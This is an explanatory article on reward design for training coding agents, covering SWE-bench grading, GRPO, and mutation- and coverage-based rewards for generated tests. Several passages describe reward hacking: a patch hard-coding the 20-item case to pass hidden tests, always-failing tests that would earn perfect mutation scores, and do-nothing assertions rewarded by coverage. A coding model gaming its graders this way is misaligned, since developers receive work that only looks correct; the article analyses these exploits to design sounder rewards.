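# Automatic rewards for coding-agent skills: test generation, bug reproduction and code review

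## How a score trains a coding agent

A coding agent is a program in which a language model works on a software project by reading files, running commands, editing code and submitting a change. One way to improve the agent is reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task several times, a second program gives each attempt a score, called a reward, and a training procedure adjusts the language model so that it produces attempts like the high-scoring ones more often. A full-task reward scores the finished task, and is usually 1 if the change works and 0 if it does not. A narrow reward scores one skill used in the task, such as writing a test, reproducing a reported bug or judging another programmer's change, and does not measure whether the whole task succeeded.

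### One bug and its hidden tests

In an invented example, a project has a function that calculates how many pages a list needs. It returns `total // size + 1`, where `//` divides and rounds down. A user opens an issue (a bug report or feature request on the code-hosting site GitHub) reporting that a list of 20 items, shown ten per page, has an empty third page. The agent receives the issue's text and the repository (the project's files), and submits a patch, a proposed change to the source code.

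Suppose the agent deletes the `+ 1`. Twenty items now correctly give two pages, but 21 items also give two, so the last item doesn't appear on any page. The developers had fixed the bug by rounding up, with `(total + size - 1) // size`. Their accepted patch is the reference fix, which many papers call the gold patch.

A program grades the agent's patch by applying it and running tests hidden from the agent. One checks that 20 items need two pages. This is a fail-to-pass test, meaning that it fails on the buggy program and passes once the reference fix is applied. Two others check that 21 items need three pages and that five items need one. The buggy program already passes both, and a repair must not break them. The agent's patch passes the 20-item test but fails the other two, so its full-task reward is 0.

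In *SWE-bench* (2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues built 2,294 tasks of this form from 12 Python projects. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (changes submitted to those projects), kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the test files, and ran the tests before and after each fix. They kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. A median of 51 further tests per task check that existing behaviour still works. Under the grading protocol described in *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), an attempt is unsuccessful if even one test of either kind fails. The developers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, so the tests can pass wrong patches and fail correct ones. Jimenez and colleagues removed one obvious source of unfair failures, tests that call a function introduced only in the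 reference fix, with a name nobody could guess from the issue.

### From rewards to advantages

In reinforcement learning, the language model is the policy, which chooses what to write or do next. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Training changes these probabilities. One complete attempt, from opening the first file to submitting the patch, is called a rollout.

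A reward of 1 is much more informative on a task that the policy almost never solves than on one it always solves, so training needs an estimate of the expected reward. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older standard method, trains a second network to make this estimate, typically one about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network and instead compares several attempts at the same task.

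1. The policy attempts one task several times. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per maths question. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained agents on repository issues with six rollouts per issue.
2. The grader gives each rollout a reward.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's average from each reward. The result is the rollout's advantage. In the original version the trainer also divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread.
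4. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage.
5. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable.
6. The changed policy goes on to new tasks.

As formulas, the two versions of step 3 are:

advantage = reward − group mean

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

To keep step 5 from overshooting, a limit is set on how far one update can move any token's probability. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and two universities, gives an example in which the usual setting of 0.2 lets a token with probability 0.01 rise to at most 0.012.

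Four rollouts on the page-counting bug might come out like this:

| Rollout's patch | Hidden tests | Reward | Reward − mean | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(total + size - 1) // size` | all pass | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| `total // size` | 21 and 5 items fail | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| `(total + size) // size` | 20 items fails | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| hides the link to the last page | 20 items fails | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

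The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The update reinforces the successful rollout three times as strongly as it discourages each failed one. Step 4 treats every part of a rollout the same way, so an agent that found the right function but left out a `- 1` has its correct search discouraged along with its arithmetic mistake.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that dividing by a small standard deviation inflates the advantages, so tasks that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails get extra weight. It proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a hard task with a few successes among many failures then counts for less, though those successes may be valuable to learn from. Experimental results are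 mixed. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), a small model reached 87.1% on a set of harder school-maths problems with the division and 84.2% under REINFORCE, an older rule without it. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports worse final results with the division on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. These arithmetic results may not carry over to agents that work in repositories.

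When narrow rewards are fractions, dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify small differences. Rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 become advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and so do rewards of 0.62, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.58. A gap of 0.02 between tests therefore changes the policy as much as a gap of 0.2, even though the smaller gap may only reflect which faults the grader happened to plant.

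### Groups that teach nothing

If all four rollouts fail, the mean reward is 0, so each rollout's advantage (its reward minus the mean) is 0 and the policy doesn't change. The same happens if all four succeed, since every reward then equals the mean of 1, or if four generated tests each score 0.6.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the update exactly for rewards of 0 or 1. If k of a group's G rollouts succeed, the update moves the policy away from the failures and towards the successes, and its size scales with √(k(G − k)) / G. For a group of four, this factor is 0 when none or all succeed, 0.43 when one or three succeed, and 0.50 when two succeed. The chance that a group's rollouts all succeed or all fail is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the policy's chance of success on the task. A policy that solves a task one time in twenty,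 sampled in groups of six, gets no update from about 74% of its groups. On a collection of 215,608 maths problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight.

*DAPO* reduces the waste by discarding unanimous groups and sampling more tasks until the batch is full. Adding this step raised its model's score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50 points, the largest gain from any single step after the baseline. *DAPO* added its changes cumulatively, so this gain does not measure the step's effect on its own. The step also cannot help on a task where every rollout fails, which is the extreme case of a sparse reward.

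### What "verifiable" means

Here, a reward is verifiable if a program computes it by running code or by comparing the agent's output with a stored answer. The hidden tests run code. *DAPO* compares answers on its maths problems, with a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the stored one and −1 if it does not. Much of the earlier work instead used a reward model, a network trained on people's preferences. Such a network is accurate only near the examples it was trained on, and the policy drifts away from them as it trains. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* gives this as a reason to prefer fixed rules.

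A fixed rule should give the same patch the same reward every time, but with real software this takes work. *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) turned the SWE-bench tasks into test-writing exercises, but had to drop 311 of the 2,294 because the reference fix did not run without errors or did not reliably pass its own tests. In some tasks from the web framework Django, requests occasionally returned a server error unrelated to the change. Slow tests in the algebra library SymPy timed out.

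A repeatable score can still be a wrong measure of the skill. Suppose a patch keeps the old formula but adds a line before it that returns 2 when the total is 20. The patch passes all three hidden tests every time, yet a list of 30 items still gets an empty fourth page. GRPO uses only the rewards it receives, so in the group of four above this patch would have received the same +0.75 as the real repair. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels measure agreement with the benchmark's tests rather than whether the program does what it should. Agent-written tests have the same weakness. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) notes that a valid fail-to-pass test can cover just one symptom of an issue and so steer the repair towards a partial patch.

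### Three skills and their graders

The page-counting bug also yields three smaller exercises, each with a grader of its own.

| Skill | The agent receives | It hands in | The grader runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test generation | a program | a test | the test, on mutants: copies of the program with one small deliberate fault each | share of mutants on which the test fails (the mutation score), from 0 to 1 |
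| Bug reproduction | an issue and the buggy repository | one or more tests | the tests on the buggy program, then again with the reference fix | 1 if at least one test fails before and passes after, and no test fails after; otherwise 0 |
| Code review | an issue and a proposed patch | a verdict: accept or reject | a comparison of the verdict with a stored label | 1 if they match; otherwise 0 |

For test generation, the grader starts with the repaired function and makes a mutant by changing `- 1` to `+ 1`. If a test covers only the 21-item case, the mutant still returns the expected three pages and survives. If the test also covers the 20-item case, the mutant returns three pages instead of the expected two, so the test kills it.

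In bug reproduction, the 20-item test gets a reward of 1. The 21-item test gets 0 because it passes both before and after the fix, so it doesn't reproduce the reported bug. *SWT-Bench* (Mündler et al.) uses the rule in the table to measure success when comparing agents, and a trainer can use it as a reward without changing it.

The reviewer might get the patch that deletes the `+ 1`. Its stored label is "wrong" because it failed the hidden tests when the makers of the exercise ran them, so the reviewer earns the point by answering "reject". The table shows the simplest version of this reward. Mohsin and colleagues use a variant in which the agent writes a test for its own patch and the result of that test counts as the verdict. The penalty is 0 for agreeing with the hidden tests, 0.5 for accepting a wrong patch and 0.25 for rejecting a correct one.

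### Other sources of reward

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers on reinforcement learning for software and sorts the rewards into three families. Tool-grounded rewards come from a deterministic check, such as compiling the code, running tests or measuring coverage (how much of a program the tests execute). Reference-based proxies compare the output with a stored artefact or label. Learned evaluators are models that score qualities such as readability or sound reasoning.

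Textual similarity, a reference-based proxy, takes little compute and gives even a failed attempt a graded score, but it can rank patches in the wrong order. The patch `(total + size) // size` is almost identical to the reference fix but still returns three pages for 20 items. It would score higher than `-(-total // size)`, which is correct but looks nothing like the reference fix. Masud and colleagues also class retrieval measures as reference-based proxies. These score a ranked list by how near the top the right item is, which suits tasks such as finding the file that contains a bug.

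The survey defines "verifiable" more narrowly than the definition above, applying the term only to its tool-grounded family of rewards. That family can include bug reproduction and also test generation, since the survey lists mutation coverage by name. Code review graded against a label belongs with the reference-based proxies, alongside textual similarity. The narrower definition makes sense because, although a program can compare a verdict with a label without error, the comparison doesn't run the code, and the reward is only as good as whatever produced the label. If the label came from hidden tests, the reviewer learns to predict the results of those tests, including the wrong ones.

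Masud and colleagues advise starting from the most faithful check that a task allows and adding other signals only where that check is too rare or takes too many resources. For repository issues this means running the tests, although some systems, such as SWE-RL, save resources by rewarding similarity to a reference patch instead. When a system combines signals, the survey recommends a gate, a condition that must hold before any further reward is given. Posterior-GRPO, for instance, rewards good reasoning only if the code passes its tests. In a weighted sum, a high proxy score can make up for a failed test, but fixed weighted sums are still common in the work the survey covers.

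## Rewarding generated tests for the mutants they kill

A test that passes on a working program may still miss most of the bugs that could appear in it. Mutation testing estimates how many the test would catch by deliberately adding bugs to copies of the program, called mutants. A trainer can use the mutation score, the share of mutants the test detects, or "kills", as a narrow reward for writing tests.

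### How the grader computes the score

The grader needs a reference program, a version of the code that it takes to be correct.

1. A mutation tool applies a fixed list of small edits, called mutation operators, to the reference program. Each edit produces one mutant.
2. The policy reads the reference program and writes one or more tests, together called a suite.
3. The grader runs each test on the reference program. A test that fails here earns no kills, and many graders also penalise it.
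4. The grader runs the remaining tests on every mutant.
5. It counts the mutants on which at least one test fails, and divides by the number of mutants.

mutation score = mutants killed by at least one test / all mutants

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIST-RL*, a method for training models to write tests, use six families of operators:

| Family | Example edits |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | `a + b` becomes `a - b` |
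| Relational | `x < y` becomes `x <= y`, `x >= y` or `x != y` |
| Logical | `and` becomes `or` |
| Assignment | `+=` becomes `-=` |
| Constant | a number n becomes n + 1, n − 1, −n, 0 or 1; a string becomes empty; `True` becomes `False` |
| Unary | `-x` becomes `+x` |

The relational edits check whether tests cover boundary cases. `x <= y` and `x < y` differ only when the two values are equal, so a test has to use equal values to kill a mutant that swaps one for the other. Other lists of edits overlap heavily with this one. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) uses arithmetic, relational, logical and constant operators, and adds one that modifies the value a function returns. This list produced 60,780 mutants from functions that pull requests had changed in three large Python libraries (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas).

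Step 3, the check on the reference program, prevents an easy exploit. Without it, a test that fails on every program, such as `assert False` or a test that misspells the function's name, would kill every mutant and get a perfect score. Under GRPO, the policy would soon write almost nothing but such tests. With the check, a test kills a mutant only if it passes on the reference program and fails on the mutant.

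The check also makes the reference program the standard of correctness. If that program contains a bug, a test that exposes the bug fails in step 3 and gets no reward, while a test that expects the buggy output passes.

Graders differ on what counts as failing on a mutant. Mohsin and colleagues count a mutant as killed only when an assertion fails, so a crash gets no credit. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* drops a mutant from the analysis if the run times out or the test files fail to load, because such a result gives no information about the mutant. The assertion rule is stricter, and its drawback is that when a fault shows up only as an exception, a test has to catch the exception and assert something about it to get credit.

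### Four tests and five mutants

In an invented example, a shop charges 5 for delivery, but delivers free to members and on orders of 50 or more:

```python
def shipping(total, member):
    if member or total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

Tests A to D each contain one assertion, and all pass on this function. The table shows which of five mutants each test kills.

| Mutant | A: `shipping(80, True) == 0` | B: `shipping(20, False) == 5` | C: `shipping(50, False) == 0` | D: `shipping(49, False) == 5` |
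|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: `or` becomes `and` | – | – | killed | – |
| 2: `>=` becomes `>` | – | – | killed | – |
| 3: `50` becomes `49` | – | – | – | killed |
| 4: `return 0` becomes `return 1` | killed | – | killed | – |
| 5: `return 5` becomes `return 6` | – | killed | – | killed |

Tests A and B together kill two of the five mutants, a score of 0.4. Tests C and D together kill all five and score 1. Both suites contain two tests and run every line of the function. C and D do better because their order totals lie on either side of the boundary at 50.

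Even a score of 1 shows only that the tests catch the faults on the list. A version of the function that ignored `member` would pass all four tests, because none of them tries a small order from a member. No operator in the table above deletes a condition, so the tests can score 1 without covering that case.

A designer can also penalise surviving mutants, but under GRPO this is equivalent to rewarding kills. The survival rate is one minus the mutation score, so using its negative as the reward gives −0.6 to the suite of A and B and 0 to the suite of C and D, each exactly 1 lower than the suite's mutation score. GRPO removes this constant when it subtracts the group's average, so in a group of these two suites the advantages are −0.3 and +0.3 with either reward.

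### Coverage, a weaker reward

Mutation scoring takes a run for every mutant. Line or branch coverage takes only one run, but it records only that the code ran. The following test executes every line of `shipping` and takes both branches:

```python
def test_shipping():
    assert shipping(80, True) is not None
    assert shipping(20, False) is not None
```

It has full coverage but kills none of the five mutants, since they all still return a number. *Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026), a second method for training test writers, gives coverage no weight in its reward because rewarding coverage encourages assertions of this kind.

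Large gaps between coverage and mutation score also occur without any training on coverage. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports one Java exercise on which a model's tests reached 100% line and branch coverage but killed 4% of the mutants. The paper shows a typical miss in a function that validates dates, where a mutant changes `day < 1` to `day <= 1` and so wrongly rejects the first of the month. The model tended to test day 0, which both versions reject, and days well inside the month, which both accept. It often left out day 1, which kills the mutant.

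Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, trained a small model of 0.6 billion parameters with a coverage reward. Output in the right format earns 1 point and badly formatted output loses 1. A well-formatted test then loses 2 points if it crashes and 1.5 if it expects the wrong output, and if it passes it earns its branch coverage c, from 0 to 1. The model favoured easy cases under this reward, so Shi and colleagues replaced c with a curve that rises steeply near full coverage:

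coverage reward = (e^(αc) − 1) / (e^α − 1)

With α = 3, for example, raising coverage from 90% to 100% adds 0.27 to the reward instead of 0.10. Another factor increases the reward for functions that score as difficult on static measures of the source code.

On programming exercises from the website LeetCode, training raised branch coverage from 61% to 92% and the share of tests that pass from 20% to 76%. But on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems, the number of assertions per test class fell from 4.38 to 2.41. Shi and colleagues suggest that the model avoids redundant assertions because each one might fail. A coverage reward gives it the same reason to avoid useful assertions, since calling the function earns the coverage and checking the result only adds a chance of failure.

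HumanEval+ also makes it hard for a coverage reward to separate good test suites from poor ones. Shi and colleagues measured 97% branch coverage there for CodeRM-8B, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to write tests. Zhu and colleagues found that the same model killed 45.53% of mutants on the same problems. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different set-ups, but the gap is very wide. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests have limited ability to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones, and they propose adding mutation.

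### MIST-RL and the value of a new kill

Adding a passing test can never lower the mutation score of the whole suite, so a policy rewarded with that score has no reason to stop writing tests, and many of them will repeat earlier ones. Zhu and colleagues had CodeRM-8B write 20 tests for each HumanEval+ problem. The first five typically accounted for more than 85% of the final mutation score, and about 60% of the later assertions checked logic on which earlier tests had already killed every mutant.

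*MIST-RL* therefore rewards a test only for mutants that no earlier test in the suite has killed. If C and D come first in the shipping example, A and B kill no new mutants.

Rewarding each test for what it adds to the suite is a sound way to build a good suite. *TestDecision* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why for newly covered code, and the same reasoning holds for newly killed mutants. As the suite grows, a test's added value can shrink but never grow, because the suite may already cover what the test would have covered. Suppose the best possible suite has K tests. At any stage, adding all K to the current suite would close the gap to the best score, so at least one of them would close at least 1/K of the gap by itself. Always adding the most valuable test therefore leaves at most (1 − 1/K)^K of the original gap after K steps. This is less than 1/e, so the suite reaches at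 least 63% of the best possible score. The guarantee assumes that every step finds the best test available, which a language model can only approximate.

Prompting alone did not produce this behaviour in small models. *TestDecision* asked three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters for five tests per function, one at a time, and told them after each test which lines and branches remained uncovered. Tests from the strongest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, killed 33.81% of mutants both with and without this feedback. The paper concludes that the skill has to come from training.

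The *MIST-RL* reward for the test in position t has three cases:

| Result of the test | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fails on the reference program | a fixed penalty |
| Passes, kills no new mutant | −0.5 × e^(t/10) |
| Passes, kills at least one new mutant | 0.05 × quality + β × value of the new kills |

The penalty for a redundant test grows from 0.55 in first position to 1.36 in tenth. The quality term is a rule-based score that is higher for specific assertions, such as equality checks, than for general true-or-false ones. It is capped so that the policy cannot keep raising it by adding assertions. A test that kills no new mutants gets the penalty regardless of its quality score. Zhu and colleagues sum the rewards of all the tests in a suite, divide by the square root of the number of tests, and use the result as the suite's reward in GRPO with groups of eight.

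Their appendices disagree about some constants. A table of coefficients sets β to 3 and the penalty for a failing test to −1, while the pseudocode has 1 and −10. The main text gives mutants in complex code more weight, but the pseudocode treats all mutants of a function alike, each worth 1 + (number of mutants)/100. With the pseudocode's values and no quality term, the shipping tests earn:

| Tests, in order | New kills | Sum of rewards | Divided by √(number of tests) |
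|---|---|---|---|
| C, D | 3, 2 | 5.25 | 3.71 |
| A, B, C, D | 1, 1, 2, 1 | 5.25 | 2.63 |
| C, D, A, B | 3, 2, 0, 0 | 3.83 | 1.91 |

The compact suite earns the higher reward, as intended. However, the same four tests earn more when the weak ones come first, because A and B then count as new kills and avoid the penalty. Zhu and colleagues say the growing penalty pushes the policy to write its most productive tests early, but for a fixed set of tests the formula can favour the opposite order. The pressure towards strong early tests comes only from the option of writing fewer tests.

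The −100 penalty for a suite with a syntax error or no tests is also very large, and *MIST-RL* divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. If one suite in a group of eight gets −100 and the others earn about 3, the standard deviation is about 34, and the difference between rewards of 3.71 and 1.91 shrinks to an advantage gap of 0.05. The policy learns from such groups to produce valid code, but learns almost nothing about which tests are better.

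### What MIST-RL achieved

Zhu and colleagues started training from CodeRM-8B, so comparing their model with it shows the effect of the training. The table gives the share of mutants killed by each model's tests on three collections of Python problems. It also includes Qwen3-14B, a larger general-purpose model.

| Benchmark | CodeRM-8B | Qwen3-14B | MIST-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 45.53% | 58.69% | 74.03% |
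| MBPP+ | 61.08% | 66.50% | 70.27% |
| DS-1000 | 49.08% | 53.20% | 57.90% |

The gain on HumanEval+ is 28.5 percentage points, about three times the gain on either of the other two sets. The average HumanEval+ suite also shrank from 7.61 tests to 6.14. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded all kills instead of only new ones, the HumanEval+ score fell to 65.1%. When they removed the redundancy penalty, the score stayed high but the average suite grew to 14.2 tests.

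The MIST-RL paper also used the tests to choose between candidate programs. Another model wrote ten solutions to each HumanEval+ problem, and the one that passed the most test suites was chosen. The chosen program was correct for 48.78% of problems with MIST-RL's tests and 45.73% with CodeRM-8B's. Random choice would succeed on about 22.5% of problems, and a perfect selector on 70.12%. The two models differ by five of the 164 problems, and by only two when there are 20 candidates per problem. So a large increase in mutation score made the tests only slightly better at identifying correct programs.

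One mutant in the paper shows the kind of test the reward is meant to produce. The function `move_one_ball` checks whether rotating a list can sort it by trying every rotation from one place upwards. The mutant starts at two places. CodeRM-8B tested the list [3, 4, 5, 1, 2], which the mutant handles correctly. The trained model tested [2, 1], which needs a rotation of exactly one place, so its test killed the mutant.

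An appendix describes a shortcut that could remove mutants like this from the reward. To save time, the grader first selects "vulnerable" mutants, which include those that a simple smoke test (a quick check that a program basically works) can kill. It then scores the policy's tests on the selected mutants only. Suppose the smoke test for `shipping` consists of A and B. It kills mutants 4 and 5, so the grader drops mutants 1 to 3. C kills mutant 4 and D kills mutant 5, so C and D now earn exactly as much as A and B. If the policy writes C and D after A and B, it receives a redundancy penalty for the two tests that check the boundary.

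How much this matters depends on the smoke test, which Zhu and colleagues do not specify. A shallow test would leave only easy mutants, whereas a thorough one would keep most of the hard mutants and discard mainly equivalent mutants, which no test can kill because they behave exactly like the original. The ablations do not include a run without the filter. The trained model killed some hard mutants, so either the filter let some hard mutants through or what the model learned on easy mutants carried over to hard ones.

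### Ockhamareto

Huang and colleagues approach redundancy differently. In *Ockhamareto*, the policy writes a whole suite in one go, and the grader scores it for quality:

quality = 0.2 × share of tests that pass on the reference program + 0.8 × mutation score

A suite that does not run gets 0. Huang and colleagues add a bonus for short suites without fixing in advance how many kills an extra test must bring. They compare the eight suites in a GRPO group. One suite beats another if it is at least as good on both quality and number of tests, and strictly better on at least one. The suites that no other suite beats form the Pareto front, and only these get the bonus, which is 0.15 plus up to 0.15 more for having few tests.

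A group of four suites from the shipping example shows the effect:

| Suite | Tests | Quality | Beaten by | Bonus | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, D | 2 | 1.00 | none | 0.15 | 1.15 | +0.24 |
| A, B, C, D | 4 | 1.00 | C, D | 0 | 1.00 | +0.09 |
| C | 1 | 0.68 | none | 0.30 | 0.98 | +0.07 |
| A, B | 2 | 0.52 | C, D; also C | 0 | 0.52 | −0.39 |

The four-test suite would tie with the suite of C and D on quality alone, so only the bonus separates them. The bonus also brings the single test C almost level with the four-test suite, so the weight of the bonus matters. When Huang and colleagues doubled both parts of the bonus, suites shrank from 2.60 tests to 2.31 on average, and the mutation score fell from 49.9% to 47.2%.

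Comparing suites within the group makes sense because functions differ in how many tests they need. Huang and colleagues sampled 50 suites from each of four models for 100 functions and looked for the number of tests after which more added little benefit. The median was three, with a range of one to 14, and neither a function's length nor its complexity predicted the number. A fixed penalty schedule like MIST-RL's would therefore be too strict for some functions and too lenient for others.

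The other addition deals with credit inside a suite. Under ordinary GRPO, a redundant test in a good suite gets as much reinforcement as the test that did the work. *Ockhamareto* adjusts the advantage test by test. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a suite of three passing tests and 100 mutants, in which the tests are the first to kill 40, 2 and 0 mutants:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
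| First kills | 40 | 2 | 0 |
| Share of all mutants | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Minus the average (0.14) | +0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 |
| Times 0.5, added to every token of the test | +0.13 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

A test that fails on the reference program gets a negative share instead of credit for its kills. The adjustments sum to zero across the tests, so they shift credit within the suite without changing its overall standing in the group. They can also penalize useful tests. Test 2 found two faults that test 1 missed, but its adjustment is almost as low as that of test 3, which found none.

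The order of the tests matters here too, because only the first test to kill a mutant gets credit for it. With the order A, B, C, D in the shipping example, A gets the credit for mutant 4 although C kills it too. Huang and colleagues accept this bias because they want the strongest tests at the front, where developers are most likely to run them. The program applied the adjustment to only 67.8% of training rollouts. In the others, it could not reliably match the text of the tests to the policy's tokens, so it fell back on ordinary GRPO.

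### Results on UnLeakedTestBench

The main evaluation uses UnLeakedTestBench, a set of 3,909 functions from real Python projects. Huang, Zhang and colleagues built it to be harder than textbook exercises (*Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions*, 2025). They kept only functions with a cyclomatic complexity (a count of independent paths through the code) of at least 10, and removed those whose tests already appeared in public training data. Tests generated by twelve language models killed 40.21% of the mutants on average.

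For *Ockhamareto*, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on about 10,500 other functions from the same source. They tested it on 2,126 functions from the benchmark, leaving out those with more than 500 mutants. Only the first five tests of each suite counted, and a suite that did not run scored 0.

| Training | Mutation score | Tests counted per suite | Tests that pass on the reference program |
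|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 2.53 | 27.6% |
| GRPO with the quality score only | 18.9% | 3.43 | 42.0% |
| MIST-RL, reimplemented | 31.3% | 4.67 | 72.7% |
| Ockhamareto | 49.9% | 2.60 | 68.8% |

Part of the rise in mutation score from 14.5% to 49.9% comes from the model learning to write tests that pass on the reference program. Before training, barely a quarter of its tests did, and the rest could not validly kill mutants. On HumanEval+, where 86% of the untrained model's tests already passed, *Ockhamareto* raised the score by less, from 69.1% to 81.6%.

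The MIST-RL row is less reliable than the others. Huang and colleagues reimplemented the method on their own model and describe it as writing one test per rollout, but the pseudocode of Zhu and colleagues takes a whole suite and returns a single reward for it. The limit of five tests also affects the comparison, because it excluded most of the 12 to 16 tests per function that the untrained model and both rival methods wrote, but almost none of the roughly three that *Ockhamareto* wrote. Still, *Ockhamareto*'s first test alone killed 33.3% of mutants, more than the first five tests from the reimplemented MIST-RL combined.

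The plain GRPO result is hard to reconcile with the ablations. The model scored 41.2% with only the bonus for short suites and 40.0% with only per-test credit, so either addition alone more than doubles plain GRPO's 18.9%. Using both adds only about nine points more. The jump from plain GRPO is surprising because neither change alters the quality score itself, and a poorly tuned baseline could account for some of it.

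The larger concern is wrong tests, which the reward does little to prevent. After *Ockhamareto* training, only 68.8% of tests pass on the reference program, though suites that do not run at all lower this figure. In a suite of five, one failing test lowers the quality score by 0.04, which killing another 5% of the mutants offsets. The only other penalty is for that test's own tokens. Masud and colleagues describe this weakness of weighted sums in their survey. The trade-off also worsens with model size. For trained models of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, the mutation score rises from 49.9% to 54.3% and 61.0%, while the share of passing tests falls from 68.8% to 64.2% and 60.1%. A developer who received these tests would have to work out whether each failure came from the program or the test.

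TestGenEval-Lite, whose tasks come from real repositories such as Django, is the benchmark in the paper closest to a coding agent's work. On it, *Ockhamareto* killed 23.1% of mutants, compared with 18.4% for the reimplemented MIST-RL and 16.6% for the untrained model. This gain is among the smallest across the paper's benchmarks. *Ockhamareto*'s tests passed on the reference program 57.6% of the time, compared with 85.0% for MIST-RL's.

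### Computing cost

Mutation scoring takes a lot of computing because every suite has to run against many programs. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) reports that mutmut, a widely used Python tool, generated 2,841 mutants and took 6,806 seconds to process the HumanEval problems. That is about 2.4 seconds per mutant, so 46 mutants would take about 110 seconds.

Huang and colleagues would have needed roughly the same time, about 110 seconds, to score each suite. They cut this to about 1 second by building each function's mutants once, before training, and reusing them for every suite. Their training ran for 240 steps, with 32 functions per step and eight suites per function, for a total of 61,440 suites. Scoring them all would have taken almost 1,900 hours of machine time at 110 seconds each, but takes about 17 hours at 1 second each. Zhu and colleagues save time by not running a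 mutant again once a test in the suite has killed it.

Even with prebuilt mutants, running tests took about 60% of the training time for *Ockhamareto*. Training took 18 hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors (144 processor-hours) for the 4-billion-parameter model and 72 hours on 64 of them (4,608 processor-hours) for the 27-billion-parameter model. Including all ablations and trial settings, the project used about 15,000 processor-hours.

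Mutants can be built in advance when the reference program stays the same throughout training, but not when they have to come from code the policy has just written. In Mohsin and colleagues' setup, a second model writes eight subtly wrong variants of the agent's own patch, and the agent's test has to reject them. Every new patch therefore needs new mutants, and according to *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, a language model takes 7 to 12 times as long as mutmut to produce a mutant.

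## Whether tests that kill mutants also catch real bugs

Mutants are useful for training only if a test that detects them also tends to detect the mistakes programmers make. Most mutants change a single symbol, while a real bug can be a forgotten case or a misreading of what users wanted. Software-testing researchers have studied this link for years, mostly on Java programs, and their results conflict.

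### Evidence from real faults

The usual argument for mutants is the coupling effect. A complex fault is coupled to a set of simple ones if a test that detects all the simple faults also detects the complex one. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, looked for this effect in 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs. For each bug, they built pairs of test suites that differ only by one test that exposes the bug, then checked whether that test also kills mutants that the rest of the suite misses. They found that 73% of the bugs were coupled to mutants. Another 10% would need new or stronger mutation operators, and the remaining 17% were not coupled to any mutants.

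Just and colleagues also produced 35,141 suites with three automatic test generators that predate language models. Across the experiments, suites that detected more mutants tended to detect more real bugs. The correlation was statistically significant, did not depend on code coverage, and was stronger than the correlation between statement coverage and real bug detection.

Later researchers objected that suite size could explain such results. A suite of 100 tests usually kills more mutants and finds more bugs than a suite of ten, so mutation score and bug detection can rise together even if the score predicts bug detection no better than the number of tests does. When Papadakis and colleagues controlled for suite size in 2018, the correlation between mutation score and real-bug detection became weak. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) treats this finding as a reason for caution in its own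 experiments. One experiment compares a suite of 43 tests with one of 1,708, so the paper also reports kills per test.

Inozemtseva and Holmes raised the same objection to coverage in 2014. According to It Will Never Work in Theory's summary, *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2021), they generated 31,000 test suites for five Java systems of up to 724,000 lines and found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and effectiveness. They measured effectiveness by mutants killed, so the study supports preferring mutation score to coverage only if mutants are a good stand-in for real bugs.

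These studies mostly used tests written by people. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, repeated the analyses with more than 100,000 tests that 11 language models wrote for 318 Java methods, each of which had once contained a real bug. When the models saw the fixed version of a method, mutation score was a useful indicator of which models wrote tests that caught the bug. This held even with suite size held constant, and there was little evidence that size was driving the correlation.

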